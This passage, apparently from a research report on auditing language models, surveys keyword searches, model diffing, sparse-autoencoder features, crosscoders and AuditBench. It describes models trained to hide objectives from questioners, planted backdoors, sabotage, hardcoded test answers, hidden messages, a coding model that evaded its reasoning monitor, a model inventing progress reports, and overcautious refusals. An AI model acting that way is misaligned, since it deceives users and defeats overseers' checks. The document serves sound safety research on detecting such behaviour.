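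It is also hard to find out how many cases the keywords missed. In the example, the 40 missed cases are spread over nearly 995,000 unflagged transcripts, about one in every 25,000. The auditor would need a random sample of about 75,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Running the classifier on that sample would produce about 750 false alarms.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a two-stage search of 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that users were adopting distorted beliefs or handing over their judgement. The first stage used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of keywords to discard clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. In a validation test, the first stage kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem. Discarding what is clearly irrelevant is usually safer than selecting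 what looks relevant, because unusual cases stay in the search by default. A keyword rule can also work this way if the auditor can name words that reliably mark irrelevant transcripts.

### Blind spots

A classifier detects only what its designers built it to detect. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a classifier, LlamaGuard-3, to detect unsafe content, but counts refusals of harmless requests by phrase matching. Refusing to answer a harmless question is safe content, so LlamaGuard would label it "safe" and miss the refusal. In the researchers' test on fine-tuned models, LlamaGuard usually gave lower refusal rates than the phrase list did. They caution that phrase matching is less reliable for base models, which have not learned the stock refusal phrases.

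Models used as judges also have dispositions, including a tendency to refuse. In the *XSTest* study, GPT-4 refused to classify 11 of the Mistral model's most dangerous answers. In *SORRY-Bench*, asking Llama 3 8B to reason before its verdict lowered its kappa from 0.39 to −0.51, because it often declined to judge. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) avoids this problem by matching phrases and then having people review the responses.

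A classifier detects only behaviour that someone specified in advance, which is a more serious limit for an auditor looking for surprises. A classifier for flattery would not have detected ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. A scan of the whole vocabulary doesn't require the auditor to guess the behaviour first, but it produces many candidates and finds only tendencies that change how often particular words appear.

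However, an LLM judge can work from a looser instruction. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then explain whether the assistant had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's published rules for its models. The search found an assistant that ended eight consecutive turns with the same offer to continue, which a count of repeated phrases could also have found. It also found ChatGPT promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and then inventing progress reports. That behaviour has no unusual word to count. Because the search depends on users' reactions, it is likely to miss harmful habits that users enjoy or never notice.

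A word count makes different errors. It includes words that are negated or quoted: "This is clearly not a test" contains the word "test", and so does a request to translate a sentence about tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses such cases by instructing its judge to answer "no" if the model considers that the user may be testing it and then rejects the idea. The judge must also answer "no" if the model recognises that a question comes from a benchmark but doesn't infer that the user wants to evaluate it. A word count can also miss paraphrases. In one of OpenAI's examples of metagaming, o3 wrote both "they may monitor" and "they will see I executed code". A search for "monitor" would find the first phrase but miss a transcript that contained only the second.

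Neither method works on written reasoning if the model stops mentioning its hacks, as happened increasingly often in Google's small training run. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), GPT-4o monitored the reasoning of a model that was learning to program. The model often mentioned its cheating in plain words such as "Let's hack", which a phrase search could also have caught. When OpenAI penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one example, the model reasoned about how to fix the program, then replaced the line that checked the result with a command that does nothing. The cheating was still visible in the code, but the monitor could read only the reasoning.

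## Finding differences between two models: words, descriptions and internal features

An auditor comparing two models often doesn't know what has changed. Researchers call an open-ended search for differences "model diffing", after the "diff" programs that show which lines of code have changed. Word counting should do well at this task, since an auditor can scan the vocabulary without specifying a behaviour in advance.

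Such scans have found differences. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that "testament to" appeared 222 times per million words in model-written English and 7 times per million in comparable human text. The phrase was common in instruction-tuned models from several companies but rare or absent in base models, so later training probably introduced it. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) ranks the two-word phrases in 145,090 texts by log-odds score. GLM-4-32B stood out for "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", and Gemma-4-31B for "you're just" and "fancy way".

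GLM's phrases suggest effusive praise and Gemma's suggest a dismissive tone, but someone has to interpret them and can get it wrong. The top phrases for gpt-oss-20b included "merkle root" and "audit trail", which partly reflect the topics it wrote about. When Sun and colleagues extracted the most characteristic phrases of base models, they got mostly common words such as "the" and "you", which leave little to interpret.

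### Two ways to describe a difference

Kempf and colleagues compared two automated methods that use one sentence to describe each difference between two models. Both methods start from the same set of answers by the models to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.

In the description method, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists how they differ. A program replaces the names "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" count as the same kind of difference. It then groups the differences by meaning, and Gemini summarises each group in a sentence. The program attributes the behaviour to the model with the most differences in the group, but discards the group if that model's share is below 65%.

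The feature method passes all the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, used only to read them. A sparse autoencoder splits Llama's internal activity into features, and a program counts how many of each model's answers activate each feature. Gemini then labels the features whose counts differ most and turns them into sentences. Kempf and colleagues gave Llama the prompt as well as the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

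To test whether the sentences generalise, the researchers collected answers to 500 new prompts. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each pair of answers without knowing which model was supposed to show the behaviour. It chose one of the answers or neither. This gives two scores:

frequency = pairs where the judge chose an answer / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it chose the predicted model / pairs where it chose an answer

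Earlier work combined how often a behaviour appears and how often it points to the right model into one number, which hides the useful distinction between rare, reliable signals and common, weak ones. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model gets the same combined score, 0.1, as one that appears in every pair but points to the right model only 55% of the time.

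Three other language models rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for interestingness, meaning its value to a researcher if true, and for abstraction. A sentence about single words or punctuation scores 1 for abstraction, and one that describes a broad tendency scores 5.

### What the two methods found

The researchers made three comparisons. One was between Qwen-2.5-7B and a copy trained on risky financial advice, which had become harmful more generally. Another was between gemma-2-9b and a copy trained to assume that the user is a woman. The last was between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, where nobody knew the answer in advance. These are some of the differences they found:

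| Method | Difference | Accuracy | Frequency | Interestingness | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Altered Qwen gives unethical or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Description | Altered Qwen gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Feature | Altered Qwen uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |
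| Description | Newer Gemini organises information in tables | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Feature | Newer Gemini uses more vertical bars and hyphens to draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.0 | 1.33 |

Overall, the two methods generalised about equally well. On the altered models, both averaged above 87% accuracy. On the Gemini versions, descriptions averaged 63.4% and features 72.3% (guessing would give 50%). Both scored low on interestingness, averaging between 1.8 and 2.7. They differed most clearly in abstraction, where descriptions averaged 3.8 to 4.3 and features 2.4 to 3.5.

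The interestingness ratings are hard to trust. The sentence about connecting words scored 4.33, while the plain statement that the model gives harmful advice, which is what an auditor most needs to know, scored 2.67. The abstraction scale is more straightforward, but any sentence about word choice scores low on it by definition. "This model says 'goblin' more often" would get a 1 or 2, although that observation led OpenAI to a reward with unintended effects. The raters were told, however, that a sentence with low abstraction can be valuable.

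Only the description method detected that the altered Qwen model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. A word count would have shown this immediately, because it starts with the total number of words. The description method also reported that the altered models invented more facts, with an accuracy of about 72%. This result is weaker than it looks, because the judge's instructions barred it from using knowledge outside the texts provided. It could catch contradictions but wasn't supposed to check facts.

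For the Gemini versions, Kempf and colleagues checked the other methods' findings with pattern searches. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, from 5.2% to 11.1%. If these percentages refer to the 1,000 original answers, the rise in tables is about 12 standard deviations and the rise in equations about 4.8. Both would pass the strict threshold for a scan of 50,000 words, so counting characters could probably have found these differences without a language model.

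Neither method discovered that the altered Gemma model assumed its users were women. The model did so when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal the assumption. The researchers collected 200 more answers to each of those 57 prompts from both the original and altered models. Both models assumed a female user in under 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. A word count would almost certainly have failed on these answers too. To find this kind of behaviour, an auditor needs prompts that bring it out, and choosing them requires some idea of what the behaviour might be.

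The judge was also inconsistent about gender. Two answers from the altered model recommended modest clothing "especially for women", and the judge classified one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral.

### Where the models disagree about the next token

Kempf and colleagues also tried comparing the models token by token. They took answers written by one model, fed them to both, and calculated how strongly the models disagreed at each point about what should come next:

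score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, which Sullivan and Koller also used to measure language drift. H₁ and H₂ are the models' entropies, which are high when a model is unsure what comes next. At the points with the highest scores, the researchers had each model continue the text 20 times, then asked a language model to describe the differences.

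The differences were mostly in formatting. In one answer about a system of equations, the newer Gemini version began the equation with double dollar signs in all 20 continuations, while the older version used single dollar signs in all 20. Elsewhere, one version wrote headings where the other used bold text. Kempf and colleagues suggest that token-based methods may be inherently poor at finding more abstract differences.

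This is a reasonable warning for word counts, because formatting can dominate any list of small textual differences. But it doesn't test them, because a word count adds up uses across all the answers, while this method looks for single points of strong disagreement. Dividing by the entropies also favours points where both models are confident, often because each follows a fixed formatting convention.

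An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one model chooses double dollar signs with a probability of 99% and the other chooses single ones with the same probability. The score is about 40. At another point, both models are choosing a metaphor with high uncertainty (an entropy of 2 each). They agree except that one picks "goblin" 1% of the time and the other 0.01%. The score is about 0.009, more than 4,000 times lower, even though one model picks the word 100 times as often. Word counts over enough answers would easily reveal this difference.

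### Counting features instead of words

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, developed the feature method that Kempf's team adapted. Their sparse autoencoder works in two steps:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the reader model's internal activity at one token. The encoder turns x into a list of 65,536 feature values, called a, and the decoder uses that list to produce x̂, an approximation of x. The function σ and a penalty during training keep most of the values at zero, so each feature tends to respond to one recognisable property, such as mentions of dogs. A language model labels each feature by comparing passages that activate it with passages that don't.

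Jiang and colleagues record whether each feature was active at any token in a text. For each feature, they then subtract the share of one model's answers that activate it from the share of the other's. Yakura and colleagues used a very similar method to find the words ChatGPT favours, comparing the share of documents that contain each word.

Counting features this way therefore misses repetition within an answer and is inflated by longer answers, just like counting the transcripts that contain a word. Subtracting one share from the other also favours common features, as it favoured common words in the Senate speeches. Jiang and colleagues kept only features with a gap of more than 3 percentage points, which would exclude a feature that appeared in 0.1% of one model's answers and 2% of the other's, a 20-fold difference.

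Features are useful because they can respond to meaning or structure. When the researchers searched for answers in which a model was stuck in a loop, a standard search by meaning returned a text about corrupted memory. A search using features returned actual loops, such as one that kept repeating "de la peur" ("of fear"). No list of words would cover such cases, because any words can repeat, but a program that counts repeated phrases within each answer could find many of them.

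Features also showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models. Given a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended with a question about a basket, it pointed out that nobody had mentioned a basket and answered several possible readings. No characteristic word marks this behaviour, but some of the largest differences do involve specific words. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with affirmations such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!" 50.9 percentage points more often than the next-highest model. Counting opening words would have found this difference.

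In another test, Jiang and colleagues examined the training data for Tulu-3, an open model, and found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts often occurred with features for "hope" in the answers. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the examples. Tulu-3 learned the sentence and used it even in some answers to programming problems that had several parts and involved a character. A word count could have found the sentence in Tulu-3's output, but finding what triggers it also requires comparing the prompts.

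The researchers also compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without the system prompt "[You are being evaluated]". With the prompt, it was 23.4 points more likely to state the aim of a programming problem explicitly, often with a phrase like "The problem asks us to". The model might behave differently when it knows about a test, but part of the effect may come from having any system prompt at all, since a prompt saying that it was deployed in production also made its answers more structured.

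Jiang and colleagues report that features revealed larger differences than language-model descriptions did, while Kempf and colleagues found the two methods about equal. These results are compatible. When Jiang's team compared one model with many others, a judge confirmed more differences with features, and those differences covered more answers. With only two sets of answers, the methods did about equally well, and Kempf's team made only comparisons of that kind. Kempf's team had also improved the description method.

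Features required fewer tokens of processing than descriptions in every comparison, though a word count would require none. Comparing many models took 3.5 million tokens with features, partly because the feature values can be reused, and 25.3 and 27.5 million with two versions of the description method. Comparing two models took 0.7 million tokens with features and 1.3 to 1.7 million with descriptions.

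A more serious limitation for an auditor is that the autoencoder, unlike a scan of the vocabulary, may have gaps where they matter most. Only 61,521 of its 65,536 features had labels, and Jiang and colleagues think this may be because Goodfire, the company that made the autoencoder, had removed many harmful features.

### Comparing the models' internals directly

The reader model in these studies sees only text, so it can't detect a tendency that never reaches the output. A crosscoder looks inside the two models being compared. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns one set of features from the internal activity of both models as they process the same text. The auditor then looks for features that belong to only one of them. For a feature i, a standard measure is

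R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

where ‖dᴬ‖ and ‖dᴮ‖ are the strengths with which the crosscoder uses the feature to reconstruct each model's activity. A value near 1 means that the feature belongs to model A, near 0 to model B, and near 0.5 to both.

Standard crosscoders tend to miss features exclusive to one model, because training rewards features that help reconstruct both. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved some features for each model in advance. In a simulation with known answers, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false positives.

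They then compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. To test a feature, they strengthened or weakened it while the model was running and checked how its answers changed. Weakening one feature in Qwen made the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refused to do, and strengthening the same feature made it produce government propaganda. A feature in GPT-OSS controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

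The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected, because earlier research had already led Jiralerspong and Bricken to look for political features. They caution that most of the features assigned to one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, and recommend using crosscoders to find candidates that other tests must confirm. The results also varied between training runs. The broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five, one for American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's status, in two or three.

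Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of this research, calls the method "not a silver bullet" and notes that Anthropic's researchers have not applied it to frontier models. The summary suggests comparing each model update with the previous version, which might have revealed the sycophancy that appeared in GPT-4o in April 2025. But Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their version of the method can struggle to compare a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. Updates are often fine-tuned copies, so the older methods may work better for comparing them.

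### The comparison nobody in these studies made

None of these studies compared a plain word-frequency test with the other methods on equal terms. Jiang and colleagues note that term statistics could produce interpretable differences but might miss context, though they did not test this. They used BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by matching words, only to search for texts with a given property. Features generally matched or beat BM25 in those searches. That doesn't show how well word counts would find differences between models, because in a search the user has already said what to look for.

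A fair test of word counts could reuse almost everything from Kempf and colleagues. A program would rank words, short phrases and symbols by how many answers contain them, using log-odds scores and correcting for length. Gemini would then read the top entries with examples in context and write a sentence about each pattern, as it already does for features. The same judge would check the sentences on the 500 new prompts. Word counts need the sentence-writing step for a fair comparison because both existing methods rely on a language model to interpret their raw results.

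Word counts would probably do about as well as features on the two Gemini versions, where the main differences were tables, headings and equations. They might also pick up some of the financial vocabulary in the altered Qwen model, but they would be less likely to show that its advice was harmful. An auditor who ran all three methods on the same answers could see which differences the word counts missed and whether finding them justified the extra work.

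## Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can tell which differences between two models an auditor has missed only if they know how the models differ. They can create a known difference by planting a behaviour in one model without telling the auditors. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an "auditing game" in which Anthropic did this.

### The auditing game

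Anthropic trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, even where people would prefer a different answer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the researchers taught the model that reward models had 52 biases, all of them fictional. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes, whatever the dish, and for camelCase variable names in Python, where programmers normally use snake_case. Further training taught the model to hide its objective when questioned.

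Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could use the model only through its API and did not find it. The extra access evidently helped, but the successful teams all had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which they needed. One team's failure is also weak evidence that the objective couldn't be found from the model's output alone.

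One of the methods exploited a gap in the concealment training, which had taught the model to hide its objective when writing as the assistant but not when writing as the user. The researchers had the model write the user's next message, which sometimes revealed the objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that this worked in only 1.2% of samples from the original model, while having that model continue a third-person description of an assistant worked in 11.4%. The paper also describes a similar model built from Llama 3.3 70B, on which both methods failed almost completely after concealment training.

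The researchers also used sparse autoencoders and found features linked to the model's objective that were active even during harmless requests. In a later test, described in Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a language model played the game by itself and won 13% of the time. Its most important tools were interpretability and a search of the training data by meaning.

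Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so the agents probably tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling discarded some correct answers. Anthropic reports that agents often became fixated on an early hypothesis. Anthropic developed the agent on this game, so the agent might do worse on a new one.

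### What a count of "chocolate" would show

A planted habit of adding chocolate to recipes is one of the easiest biases to find by counting. Suppose an auditor asks the altered model and its original for the same 200 savoury recipes, and "chocolate" appears in 60 of the altered model's answers and 2 of the original's. The rise is more than 7 standard deviations, well above the 4.75 required in a strict scan of 50,000 words. But if the auditor sends 1,000 mixed requests that include only ten recipes, the same habit will add "chocolate" to about three answers, too few for the scan to detect.

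Some of the biases affect symbols. The model writes numbers with needless decimals, as in "31.0 days", so an auditor could search for ".0" in answers on almost any subject. Other biases make a word rarer. The model is supposed to avoid calling animals cute or telling people to see a doctor. A count could detect the missing "doctor", but only with enough medical questions, because most answers on other subjects wouldn't contain the word anyway.

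These counts would still work after the concealment training. In the Llama version, that training reduced confessions to nearly zero, but the model exploited the biases about as often as before. In one conversation, a user asked why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before the concealment training, the model's answer cited biases in reward models. Afterwards, its answer was that it found the format helpful. An auditor misled by this answer could still have counted how often the model gave probabilities in both forms.

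The counts wouldn't show what the habits have in common. Searching for words that occur together wouldn't help much either, because chocolate would appear in recipes and population figures in answers about countries. An auditor with access to checkpoints might find that all the habits grew during the same stage of training, which would suggest a common cause but not identify it.

An audit log that Anthropic published shows how easily an investigator can draw the wrong conclusion from a list of a model's odd behaviours. A Claude agent noticed that the model recommended bottled water over tap water, suggested opening several bank accounts and put chocolate in savoury dishes. It concluded that commercial interests had influenced the reward model. The model also reminded people to vote and referred to Jane Austen, which didn't fit this theory, so the agent expanded it to include cultural interests.

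The agent changed its conclusion only after searching the training data and finding more than 170 references to a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models. It then continued for more than 600 turns and ended with a list of 139 behaviours. Anthropic had planted only 52 biases, so at least 87 entries must be duplicates, subdivisions or unplanted habits. One entry is using several examples where one would be enough.

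Even the fictional study explains only where the habits came from. The model might imitate each habit it had read about, or it might pursue whatever it believes reward models score highly. It would respond differently to learning about a new bias in each case. In the Llama version, Sheshadri and colleagues rewarded the model for exploiting all but five of the biases, and it still exploited those five more often afterwards. This suggests a general objective, though the model had read about all the biases in an earlier stage.

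A stronger test introduces a new bias. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer, for example, certain words. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer followed that preference. For comparison, other versions of the article about the preference attributed it to someone else, such as a mathematician. The gap between reward models and other sources grew by 11 percentage points during training in the model built on Claude Haiku, but only slightly in the Llama version.

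A word count would measure the result of such a test well. The researcher chooses the word in advance and changes only who supposedly likes it, so a difference in the count is evidence about the model's objective.

Internal features may also connect habits that look unrelated. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active when the Llama model quoted a country's population, added needless decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active when the model read about the fictional study. But in the original Llama, it responded mainly to technical subjects such as chemistry. The researchers also knew what they were looking for when they chose it from the 20 strongest features, so they don't know whether it would have led an uninformed team to the objective.

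### AuditBench

A method that works on one model may fail on another, so for AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues combined each of the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. In each model, they planted the behaviour with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model had shown it.

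The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens of its own, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, none of which included a word count.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
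| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. For the versions with generated prompts, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent received all the answers. Petri is a separate auditing agent that puts a model through many scenarios and scores the results.

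Sparse autoencoders added little overall, as did the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activity at an intermediate layer into likely next words. The easiest models to audit were those trained on documents and taught, through supervised fine-tuning, not to confess. On these models, the five tools that use internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

The 58.0% success rate for text completion is also less general than it looks, because most of the gain came from the document-trained models, where the rate was above 80%. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well produce something similar when it continues raw text. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and had received a stronger form of concealment training that also penalised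 confessions.

Petri's shortfall against ordinary chat is less certain than the gains at the top of the table. Each figure comes from 896 runs, so the 4.6-point gap is only about two standard deviations, even if every run is independent. Petri's effect also varied by behaviour. With its summaries, the agent recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone, but recognised concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

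### Why evidence doesn't always help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested most of the tools without the agent, by checking whether the tools' output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without generated prompts, the agent never tried text completion. When it had prefilling, it often made the model begin with words the model would probably have written anyway. Automatically generating many prompts solved much of this problem, which suggests that the tools were useful but the agent used them badly.

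A tool can also distract the agent from questions that would have worked. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as with chat alone, and half of these runs tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty was worse, because it made them confess to faults they didn't have.

Even when the agent looked at the right evidence, it could draw the wrong conclusion. One model wrote fixed answers to programming tests that it couldn't solve properly. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as conversations went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

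A list of outlying words would probably cause similar problems. For example, an agent that saw more exclamation marks might also suspect sycophancy, although counting them in each turn would show the enthusiasm growing. A useful word-count tool would need to group related words, show them in context and suggest prompts that test each explanation. Researchers would then have to compare the agent's success with and without the tool, because a list that looks informative may not help.

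In AuditBench, researchers also scanned 11,060 early transcripts for behaviours other than the planted ones. In 2,240 of them, the model continued past the end of its answer and wrote a reply from the user. All but five of these transcripts came from models with the stronger concealment training. The researchers traced the behaviour to a fault in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer.

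They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. On a set of test prompts, the rate in the worst model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. As with the goblins, breaking down the cases helped identify the part of training responsible. A mistake in preparing the data had caused the invented replies, though they might have looked like an attempt to manipulate the conversation.

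Auditing is easier when a model doesn't hide its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test in which a person working with an automated agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company without hiding it. They flagged neither of two harmless models. The test included only five models, so it can't give a precise error rate.

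### Which behaviours should leave words to count

AuditBench doesn't measure whether the planted behaviours change word frequencies. The following table lists how each behaviour would probably change a model's vocabulary, judging from its description.

| Planted behaviour | Expected trace | What an auditor could count |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Strong | Compliments |
| Self-promotion | Strong | The model's own name, words of praise near it |
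| Growing enthusiasm | Strong in later turns | Exclamation marks, words such as "amazing" |
| Encouraging emotional attachment | Moderate | Words for feelings and closeness |
| Concern for animal welfare | When a request involves animals | Words such as "suffering" and "humane" |
| Defending inanimate objects | When a request involves objects | Words such as "dignity" and "respect" |
| Scepticism about AI regulation | When a user asks about specific laws | Words for costs and burdens |
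| Only positive feedback for Anthropic researchers | When a user claims to be one | Praise, missing criticism |
| Hidden messages about AI welfare | When the model believes it is writing synthetic data | Long runs of character codes |
| Deference to mistaken users | Weak | Agreement, which is often correct |
| Invented citations | Weak | References, which look like real ones |
| Fixed answers to programming tests | Weak | Ordinary code |
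| Exploitable reward functions | Weak | Ordinary code |
| Loyalty to Russia | Weak | Arguments in ordinary policy language |

Counting would probably add least for the behaviours that leave the strongest trace, such as flattery, self-promotion and emotional attachment, because the agent already found these reliably through ordinary chat. For the behaviours in the last five rows, the auditor has to judge whether a claim is true, a program works or an argument is slanted, and word frequencies are a poor guide to any of these.

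With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered that one model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, because the model behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had the model write many user messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff from different AI companies, asked the model for feedback, and noticed the favouritism. It succeeded in 15 and 14 of 16 runs on the two versions of the model with weaker concealment training.

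Counting words could have helped analyse the messages that the altered model wrote as the user. An auditor could have the altered model and the original Llama each write 1,000 user messages, then compare how often each word appears. "Anthropic" would probably be among the words with the largest increase, since the planted behaviour depends on it. Some triggers might therefore be easier to find in these messages than in the model's answers, because an auditor would need to know the trigger to elicit the behaviour in an answer.

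The same approach could work with text completion. An auditor could give both models neutral openings such as "Dear" and scan the continuations for outlying words. If these included words about AI legislation, for instance, the auditor might ask about that topic. This method would work best on models trained on documents, so an auditor would still need other methods for behaviours learned from conversations.

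### Words that the model hasn't written

Internal activity can reveal the subject of a model's training before the model writes a single word about it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, demonstrate this with a method called the Activation Difference Lens. They give 10,000 samples of unrelated text to a model and to a copy trained further on a narrow subject. At each of the first five tokens, they average the difference between the two models' activity in the middle layer:

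δⱼ = average over all samples of (hⱼ in the trained copy − hⱼ in the original)

Here hⱼ is the list of numbers that represents a model's activity at token j. Both models process the same text, so most of the text's contribution cancels out, leaving a change that appears whatever the text.

The researchers interpret this difference in two ways. Patchscope inserts the difference into the model's activity at the end of a prompt that repeats tokens, then records which tokens the model predicts. Steering adds a multiple of it to the model's activity as it generates text, which pushes the text towards the subject of the training.

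For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead. The token list resembles the result of a word count against the original model, but it comes from text unrelated to finance that the model didn't write.

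The test covered 33 models with known training. An agent running on GPT-5 read the method's results, asked each pair of models up to five questions and described the purpose of the training. It identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the models. An agent without the method did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The gap was proportionally larger for details, where 30% of the first agent's descriptions earned one of the two highest grades, compared with 1% of the second's.

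The high success rate is partly due to an easy standard. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the agent passed if it recognised that the subject was baking, even if it named none of the false facts. Knowing the subject is a good start for an audit, but it doesn't show what the model will do. For example, a model might produce "stocks" and "investments" whether it was trained on sound financial advice or bad advice.

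A more serious concern is that narrow training makes the task artificially easy. Minder and colleagues suspect that when every training example concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards baking, even in unrelated text. To test this, they removed the average difference from the activity of three trained models. All three got worse at predicting their training text, and two got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if they are right. The third changed little on ordinary text, where the test was less reliable.

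The trace also became much fainter when the researchers added one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Mixing the data also made one small model learn the false facts less well, but it had much less effect on the other two. A developer could therefore train a model on a narrow subject without leaving an obvious trace.

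Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method might therefore have missed the reward behind the goblins, since that reward was one part of much broader training. The same concern applies to AuditBench, whose conversation-trained models learned from an equal mix of demonstrations and ordinary chats. This may be one reason they were harder to audit than the document-trained ones.

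### Comparing weights and predictions

An auditor can avoid choosing any text by comparing the models' weights directly. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original model's weights in a layer from the trained model's and apply the decomposition that Miyashita used to find under-trained tokens:

ΔW = W_trained − W_original = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each uᵢ is a direction in the layer's output, and σᵢ measures how strongly the training changed the layer along it. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each matrix they examine. They then monitor the model as it runs and flag any text that produces unusually high or low activity along one of these directions.

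Researchers tested a monitor on models with a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In nine set-ups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of texts containing the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary texts. It was less consistent on other models that had been trained to forget certain topics, flagging 36% to 95% of questions about those topics.

A word count would almost certainly miss such a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. But the strongest directions sometimes reflect habits that an auditor could also count. Zhong and Raghunathan studied three popular open models and found directions related to emoji use, mathematics and prompt-writing for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed the emoji habit in the models' output and checked their findings against the public training data of one model, OLMo.

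Later work applied similar ideas to AuditBench. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest direction of the weight difference to isolate the planted behaviour. This method worked much better than earlier ones on the document-trained models but hardly helped with the conversation-trained models. A second method, which exaggerates the differences between two models' predictions as one of them generates text, did about as well. It can also work without the original model by using a safety instruction to create the comparison.

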